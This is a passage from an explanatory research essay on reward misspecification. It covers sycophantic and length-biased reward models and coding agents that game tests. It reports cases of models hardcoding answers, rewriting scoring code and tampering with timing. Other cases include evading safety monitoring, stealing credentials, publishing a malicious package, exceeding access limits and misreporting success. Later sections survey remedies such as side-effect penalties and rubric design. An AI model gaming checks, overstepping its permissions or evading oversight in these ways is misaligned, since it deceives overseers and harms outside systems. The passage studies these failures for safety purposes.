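A judge's bias toward long answers can carry over to the model it trains. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to score answers during training, and the average answer became 37% longer for Qwen3-8B and 33% longer for Llama-3.1-8B. Feng and colleagues treat growing length as a warning sign of reward hacking, but Qwen3-8B's score on a set of school maths problems also rose from 32% to 92%, so some of the extra text was probably useful working. Its chat scores rose too, but they are weaker evidence of improvement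 because GPT-5 also graded the chats.

### How often does agreement beat the truth?

Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy using only questions that a reward model got right without help. They added a message in which the user suggested an answer, and recorded how often the reward model gave that answer its top score.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
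| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of the five agreed with a wrong user about a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise answer. The DeBERTa figures may reflect confusion more than flattery, since that model also did worse when given a correct suggestion.

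The reward models were also biased against expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. Training on such scores would encourage a chatbot to sound certain whether or not it was right.

Shapira and colleagues compared whole answers instead of short suggestions. For each question with a built-in mistake, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest.

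They also checked whether these averages predicted behaviour. They had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, so generating more answers selected more strongly for reward. This stronger selection increased sycophancy on questions where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more truthful overall and more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

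Language models that judge two answers by comparing them directly seem to favor flattery more than reward models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The study's reward models were close to the human rate. All three judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

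### Could any weight on approval be right?

A critic of the misweighting diagnosis could say that approval is a bad measure of helpfulness. A thumbs-up counts the same for a useful correction as for flattery, so changing its weight can't separate the two, just as changing the weight of Facebook comments can't separate kind ones from furious ones. Wang and colleagues add that compressing many aims into one score favours surface features that tend to accompany quality, which a chatbot can often produce more easily than better reasoning.

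This objection is stronger for agreement than for length. Padding has no value, so its weight should be zero, and the newer reward models show that developers can push the weight down, even if they overshoot. But in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty on length made a model overconfident and less accurate. Agreement is good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong, so no single weight suits both cases. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the tendency to agree from their reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some useful agreement or making something else worse.

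Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a fault in the reward model. If raters prefer agreement to truth on some questions, a reward model that matches their preferences perfectly will score agreement higher on those questions. Collecting more votes from the same raters would only make the model match that preference more closely.

But a bad measure can still deserve some weight. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is useful information if other signals limit its influence. The weight it can safely have depends on those signals and on how strongly training optimizes for reward. If the optimization is strong enough, a chatbot may learn to give answers that earn approval without helping anyone.

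Comparing the April update with the previous version of GPT-4o helps separate the two errors. The previous version was more balanced, which supports the view that the new mix of signals had the wrong weights. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the older mix hadn't removed the concern. Restoring the previous version reversed the change in weights but didn't make approval a better measure.

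## What went wrong when coding agents were rewarded only for passing tests?

A reward based on approval encourages a chatbot to please people. For programming, developers can use tests, which look more objective because they run code on chosen inputs and check the results. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such rewards are hard to game because a program computes them, but they measure something narrow.

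A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Someone who asks one for a program wants more than passed tests. The program should also work on inputs that the tests don't include. The agent should report honestly what it did and what it failed to do. It should respect the limits of the task, so it shouldn't rewrite the tests or enter systems it has no permission to use.

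Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each of 20 tests passed. If it writes a program that tries to solve the actual problem but fails on two hard cases, it scores 18. If it writes a program that stores the 20 expected answers and looks them up, or alters the tests to accept anything, it scores 20. Changing the points per test scales all the scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. The problem is that the reward omits honesty and the limits of the task. It also mismeasures correctness, because a passed test stops being a sign of working code once the agent finds another way to pass.

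### What METR found in 2025

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models gamed the scoring of tasks in software development and AI research. The report concentrates on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and METR checked the output against a known correct answer. o3 found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, it changed the scoring so that every submission passed.

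On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could read the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to bypass. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher on both sets, since METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught.

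A reward can omit a value even when the model has a good description of that value. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did. The boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, by contrast, had no knowledge of what a race was for.

METR then tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

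| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| This will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these instructions clearly helped, since the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, though other wording might do better. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small replication in which o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions again made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation cut the cheating to three runs out of ten.

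These tests can't show directly that training rewards caused the cheating. METR points out that o3 earned no reward for its scores in the tests, and infers that it had learned to cheat during training on similar tasks. Rogero cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tested o3 on cases where people's instructions conflicted with what a grader would score highly. The model tended to choose what the grader would score highly, and did so more as training went on.

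The problem extends beyond o3 and beyond code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, some with no programming, and found that every model exploited flaws in the tasks, with Grok 4 among the worst. The evidence on whether more capable models exploit flaws more often is mixed. Rogero lists two studies that mostly found they do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

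### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic took models from pre-training through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. Some models found ways to cheat on those tasks and then misbehaved in other settings too.

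According to Rogero's summary of the results, models that learned to cheat became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it could have missed the problem.

A method called *inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions. Rogero adds that researchers don't have a good understanding of why this works, that later research has found gaps in the protection, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

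In another experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 *environments* (tasks with their tools and scoring) from real training that they knew to be hackable. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack in their simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' simulated systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. However, the model seemed well behaved when a task had no clear grader.

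All 80 of those environments were hackable, a far higher share than normal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its production environments in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% for faults of any kind. The experiment therefore shows what many faulty rewards can do, but the effect of a few is still unknown. The two Anthropic studies also differ on how far the misbehaviour spreads. The earlier one reported sabotage of safety research, while Qi and colleagues looked for it and found none.

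Agents can also game a reward that includes honesty. Suppose a passed task earns 1 point, and a second model checks for cheating and changes the reward to −1 if it finds any. If the second model catches 90% of blatant cheats, blatant cheating earns −0.8 on average. If it catches only 20% of subtle cheats, subtle cheating earns 0.6. An honest agent that solves half its tasks earns 0.5, so the reward favours subtle cheating. METR warns about this kind of fix, and would rather use the second model to find loopholes in the scoring and then close them. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's models piled on disclaimers, gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training after noticing this and other signs of reward hacking.

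### Why the spread matters for comparing the two errors

Earlier calculations of the loss from an omission, such as the one for the household without medicine, covered only a single task. Nobody will use the code from a programming exercise in training, so if the reward omits honesty there, the immediate loss is close to zero. The serious loss comes later, when the model behaves dishonestly in work that people rely on, and it can be much larger than anything the designer could have lost in the original exercise.

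Wrong weights might cause wider misbehaviour in the same way, but nobody has tested a reward that has all the right terms and the wrong weights. Inoculation prompting reduces the wider misbehaviour without changing the reward, only by telling the model that cheating is allowed. This suggests that the misbehaviour comes from rewarding a model for breaking rules, rather than for writing bad code.

Omitting a value may be a more dangerous error here than misweighting one. If a reward has no term for honesty, a model can earn points for obvious dishonesty, whereas overweighting bullet points mostly produces more bullet points. Overweighting approval is a harder case, because it can reward a chatbot for agreeing with a claim that it could have corrected. A very low penalty for cheating would also be a misweighting, and would probably have much the same effect as no penalty.

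### What happened in 2026

Agents continued to game tests in 2026. Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a coding software company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. Cursor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. The research group Transluce found similar behaviour in ordinary use. It examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

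In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish the task. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

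The UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. In this case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

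In August, Anthropic hypothesized that the summer's incidents were at least partly related to its failure to remove every faulty training environment. It tested this with the 80-environment experiment, but also wrote that cheating in training wasn't the only cause. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during reinforcement learning. The willingness to do harm for the sake of a task fits the hypothesis better, because the model trained on hackable environments showed it too.

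In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. In response, it cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026).

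These actions broke the limits of a task, and a reward for results alone would leave those limits out. But a developer can reward a model for respecting limits and still fail to teach it to do so, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone what was wrong with the reward.

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A reward for passing tests omits both honesty and respect for limits, but here too, that doesn't establish that such a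 reward caused the problems.

### An index of neglect

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this kind of neglect is unavoidable. They apply the economic theory of workers with several tasks to an AI agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which affect its evaluation.

In their model, the agent is driven partly by the evaluation and partly by the designer's true values, which it has absorbed to some degree. The *alignment gap*, λ, is the share that comes from the evaluation. If a quality is truly worth w and the evaluation rewards it at r, the agent acts as if the quality were worth

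λr + (1 − λ)w.

If the evaluation doesn't cover the quality, only (1 − λ)w is left. Wang and Huang call the result an effective weight, although it includes the agent's own values as well as the reward. Dividing it by w gives their *distortion index*, D. With an alignment gap of 0.6, the index works out as follows:

| Reward for the quality | Calculation | D |
|---|---|---|
| None (omitted) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
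| Half its worth | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Exactly its worth | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Twice its worth | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 | 1.6 |

If effort has diminishing returns, an agent provably never puts more effort into an omitted quality than the designer would want, and it normally puts in less. An agent that undervalues one quality more than any other moves effort away from it, just as the shopping agent moved money away from medicine.

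Omission always has the lowest index because Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation gives every covered quality a positive weight, and any positive r raises D above 0.4. But real rewards can penalise something valuable by accident. Suppose a reward subtracts points for time taken, so stopping to ask for permission loses as many points as asking is worth. Then r = −w and D = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The agent would avoid asking even though its own values favour it, whereas an agent whose reward ignored asking would still ask sometimes.

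The index also says little about how much harm an error does. Take four equally valuable qualities, and let the value of each grow with the square root of the effort spent on it. The alignment gap is 0.6 again, and the evaluation rewards every quality at its true worth except one:

| Error | Effort on that quality | Effort on each other quality | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 5% | 32% | 96% |
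| Rewarded at ten times its worth | 93% | 2% | 71% |

The best plan would spend 25% on each. In the second row, the three correctly rewarded qualities have an index of 1, which is supposed to mean no distortion, yet each gets less effort than the omitted quality does in the first row. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. A quality rewarded at twice its worth will get too little effort if it competes with one rewarded at ten times its worth, although Wang and Huang state that an index above 1 means the agent puts in too much effort.

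To use the index as a warning before release, a developer first has to list every quality that matters. The index could be a useful check on the listed qualities, particularly since developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each one. But a developer who forgot a value when designing the reward may well forget it again when making the list.

### Does every new tool make the problem worse?

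Wang and Huang also argue that the gaps grow as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because an agent can use two tools correctly and still pass the wrong output from one to the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts and a developer can afford five checks per tool, coverage falls quickly:

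| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% |

The arithmetic is right, and coverage will eventually approach zero unless spending on evaluation also grows with the square of the number of tools. How soon depends on α. If only one pair in ten interacts, 500 checks still cover 84% of the qualities at 100 tools, and coverage doesn't fall to 10% until there are about 1,000 tools.

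A bigger weakness is the assumption that each quality needs its own check. One monitor that flags any contact with a forbidden system applies to every tool and every pair. A single number can also respond to many qualities, as a weighted sum does. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that an overall score covers only one quality because it is a single number, but the evaluation in their own model is a weighted sum.

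Lower coverage also does not always mean greater distortion in this model. Suppose again that the alignment gap is 0.6, returns follow a square root, all qualities are equally valuable, and the evaluation rewards the covered ones at their true worth. The designer loses about 8% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers half the qualities, but only about 1% when it covers one in a hundred, because the agent then divides most of its effort according to its own values. With an agent that had no values of its own, the loss at one in a hundred would be about 90%, so the result depends heavily on how much of the designer's purpose the agent has absorbed.

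The proofs also assume that the evaluation is fixed. They cover an agent that neglects readable code because nobody scores it, but not one that rewrites the scoring program, as o3 did. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will begin to weaken their own evaluation by producing work harder to judge. They report no experiments on any of this, but they propose giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

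## How can a missing value be detected and protected?

A checklist can't reveal a value that its author forgot. But people often notice when a system damages something they care about, and they try to stop it. Robotics researchers have used these corrections to detect that a value is missing from the system's objective, even before anyone has said which one.

### When no weights explain a correction

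Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its objective has terms for moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. A person guides the arm by hand along a different path. The usual way to learn from this is to find the weights that best explain the new path. This method always produces weights, even if the person was keeping the coffee away from their own body, which none of the terms measures.

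In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates *situational confidence*, or β, along with the weights. The model assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the path's cost under the robot's own terms. A high β means that people nearly always choose paths those terms favour, while a β of zero means that their choices look random under those terms.

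Suppose the person had only two paths and chose the one that scores 3 points worse under every set of weights. The chance of that choice is about 5% if β is 1 and about 49% if β is 0.01. Because the choice is about ten times as likely under the low β, the robot loses confidence in every set of weights at once. This is a statistical version of the reweighting test. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the robot should adopt it, and if none does, a term is probably missing.

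Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm, and the robot compared 19 sets of weights. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their bodies, confidence was correctly low under every set of weights.

The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. Paths that avoided the body but passed over the laptop still produced low confidence, so varied demonstrations help. Low confidence can also be a false alarm, because the robot can't distinguish a missing term from a wrong model of how people move.

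A missing value is harder to detect when the objective is more flexible, because some combination of terms will explain almost any single correction. This is a problem for chatbots because their reward models can fit very varied choices, so a missing value is less likely to show up as a poor fit.

A robot with low confidence can stop and ask for help, or it can learn less from the correction. In a second study with 12 people, a robot that learned less when its confidence was low ended up closer to the wanted behaviour than one that learned from every correction, and it did no worse when it already had the right term. This stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still has no term for what the person wanted.

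### Teaching the missing term

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a lesson when its confidence is low. The person places the arm where the problem is worst, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where there is no problem. Each position should score higher on the missing feature than every later one, so a lesson with 39 positions, the average in the study, provides 741 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons and adds the network to its objective as a new term.

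The new term starts with a weight of zero. The robot then reuses the original correction, which it can now explain, to adjust the weight. The omission has now become a misweighting, which ordinary learning from corrections can reduce.

The researchers tried this on three tasks with a real robot arm, each with one feature missing. At every amount of data they tested, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones than those of a neural network trained on complete demonstrations. Another 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught features in a simulator. Their features were somewhat less accurate than an expert's, but rewards built on them still beat the network trained on an expert's demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to objectives that started with no terms. It usually beat the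 alternative, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

The researchers told people which feature to teach, whereas a real user would have to work out what was wrong. Something as abstract as comfort may be hard to teach by moving a robot's arm. The method also depends on someone seeing the damage in time to object. A person can pull a cup away from a laptop, but no single user of a recommendation system can see community well-being falling.

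### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can avoid the losses from an incomplete proxy by holding fixed the attributes it omits or by updating the proxy during optimization. They keep the compactness condition from their theorem on unlimited losses. They also assume that utility and the resource constraint are smooth, that utility never has increasing returns, and that marginal resource costs never fall as attributes grow.

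By Proposition 2, if the system can't change any attribute that the proxy omits, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the recommendation example, the total started at 18 and eventually fell to 14.1. If diversity and well-being are instead frozen at 6 each, revenue and engagement can rise only from 3 to 3.74 each, and the total rises to 19.5.

The proposition also requires the proxy to weight the included attributes correctly, because protecting the missing values does not correct wrong weights on the others. If the proxy gives revenue ten times the weight of engagement, the same freeze leads to a total of 17.8, which is worse than where the system started.

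Updating the proxy does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. Before the first update, a system could destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so in the worst case the human's best move is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for an included one.

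By Theorem 3, the human should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of resource. If their sensitivities are strictly higher than those of the omitted attributes, and the proxy again values them correctly, then close enough to the current state, anything an efficient system does to raise the proxy also raises true utility. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two. The human should therefore start with the proxy based on revenue and engagement, even though it eventually ruins the platform.

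Under Proposition 4, the human checks the state at regular intervals and reselects the most sensitive attributes each time. True utility keeps rising as long as the system can't leave the safe region between two checks, so a system that changes the world twice as fast needs checks twice as often. The guarantee no longer holds once too many attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, which can happen before the system reaches the best state.

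Proposition 5 combines the two remedies and does reach the best state. At each update, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system freezes all the others. If the system fully optimises each proxy before the next update, the recommendation example goes like this:

| Update | Attributes in the proxy | Total utility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 18 |
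| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement, diversity | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 20 |

The human in this procedure knows the level and worth of all four attributes at every step, even though they can't fit them all into one proxy. The procedure therefore works well when values are hard to include, but poorly when nobody has thought of them. Freezing could protect forgotten values in principle, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

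### Penalties for side effects

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with how much the agent changes the world. Unlike a ban on all change, this still lets the agent do its job. An agent that makes omelettes should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it shouldn't break a vase it could walk around just to save a second.

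*Relative reachability* penalizes an agent according to how much harder it has made each possible state of the world to reach. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, so the agent is penalized even if its objective doesn't mention vases. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states, so the penalty is larger.

The agent also needs a baseline to compare the current state with, and two obvious choices caused problems in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the agent compared the current state with the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be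 smashed. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action avoided both problems.

These tests favored the method because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one with the best true performance, which a designer who has forgotten a value can't measure. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is practical only in tiny worlds. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would have spilled anyway.

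*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The agent has a few extra reward functions, often random ones, and pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the most that the agent could still earn under extra reward i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says the penalty is meant to keep mistakes correctable, because fixing the reward comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to do well under the right one. In small test worlds, even random extra rewards led the agent to avoid side effects that nobody had specified.

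Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game played on a large grid of living and dead cells. The reward did not depend on the green cells, and the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect. They used only one extra reward, from a network trained on the agent's random exploration.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
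|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on any change to the grid protected green cells better in the last two tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation failed in a similar way when the researchers made its penalty strong enough, because the agent stopped moving.

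Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) considered the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found important problems unsolved in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Researchers are still working on how to choose the penalty's strength. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A harder problem is that these penalties are better suited to preventing broken vases than dishonesty, because a lie to a user doesn't necessarily put any state of the world out of reach.

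With language models, researchers have also penalised particular harms directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do each other favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harmful outcomes among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less. Automatic feedback about downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

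### Treating the reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* instead has the agent treat its given reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment, then works out which other rewards would have worked equally well there. If the training map had grass, dirt and a target but no lava, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, so the agent can tell that the lava weight in its reward is not evidence of what the designer wants.

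An agent that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose any weight on lava from −10 to 10 is equally plausible, and crossing one square of it saves two steps. The average weight is zero, so an agent that maximises its average reward would take the shortcut. Only an agent that counts the bad possibilities more heavily would go around.

The method also covers measures that agree in training but disagree afterwards. In a second test, two sensors agreed about every kind of ground in training but disagreed about lava, which the first read as grass and the second as the target. An agent that took its reward literally might head for the lava. An agent using inverse reward design could recognise that a reward based on the first sensor would have fitted the training equally well, so it had reason to doubt the second.

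Both examples depend on lava being new. The method assumes that the reward was right for the training environment, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If the delivery robot's training streets had high kerbs and its reward ignored broken parcels, the robot would take this as evidence that the designer didn't mind breakages. The usual version also needs a suitable list of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) writes the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, and an agent can't be unsure about the weight of something that no feature detects. Inverse reward design therefore helps with values that didn't matter in training, but it can make things worse for values the designer overlooked there.

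### Staying close to a trusted policy

People who do a job reasonably well respect many values that nobody has written down. For example, human drivers rarely park on a motorway ramp to raise the average speed of traffic. A designer can use this by penalising a system for departing from a trusted policy, such as one that imitates ordinary drivers.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove how far this can go. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

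true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) ÷ r.

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. It rises steeply when the new policy spends a lot of time where the trusted one almost never goes. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. But if ordinary drivers spend one ten-thousandth of their time parked on the ramp and the new policy spends half of its time there, the divergence is about 2,500, and the proxy would have to gain 30 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

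Developers of chatbots usually penalise changes in the probability of each action instead. That can miss gradual damage. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks normal at every step, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward under each method, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
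|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The last penalty prevented disaster in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the epidemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost. The system keeps whatever protection the trusted policy already gives a missing value, but nothing in the proxy rewards it for protecting that value more. The shortfall isn't always this large. The glucose proxy in this study favours cheap treatment over the patient's health, and the penalty still worked well there.

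These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found using the true reward. By the formula, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but a designer who has forgotten a value can't calculate the correlation r. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable penalty avoids doing worse than the trusted policy, not that it produces an improvement. With the usual penalty on chatbots, very large scoring errors can also let the proxy rise with almost no increase in divergence.

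### Adding items to a rubric

Developers who train a language model with a rubric can add a missing value as a new criterion, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

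Methods that select criteria automatically can add to the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that when a method favours criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones, someone also has to check that it hasn't dropped important criteria that distinguish them poorly. For example, if every current answer is polite, politeness doesn't help to rank them. A rubric that leaves it out will look fine until the model learns in training to gain points by being rude.

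Even a criterion on the list may carry too little weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses medical answers in which the most important thing is how urgently the patient needs care. That decision may be one criterion among thirty, so a model can get it wrong and make up the points with material nobody asked for. Suppose each criterion is worth one point. One answer correctly sends the patient to hospital and meets 14 other criteria, while another tells the patient to wait at home but meets 20 others. The dangerous answer wins by 20 points to 15, and its lead is only one point smaller than it would be without a criterion for urgency.

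Adding the criterion has turned an omission into a weighting problem. The developer can now make the safe answer win by giving the criterion any weight above 6. Before, the developer could not have done this without changing how the other criteria counted against each other. But the weight needed depends on the rest of the list, because each value that developers add to protect one thing can dilute the others. If someone adds ten more criteria that only the dangerous answer meets, the weight has to exceed 16.

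*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to earn points with stock phrases that suit many questions. It can't help with a value that appears nowhere in the rubric, because it adds no new criteria.

### Principles with reasons

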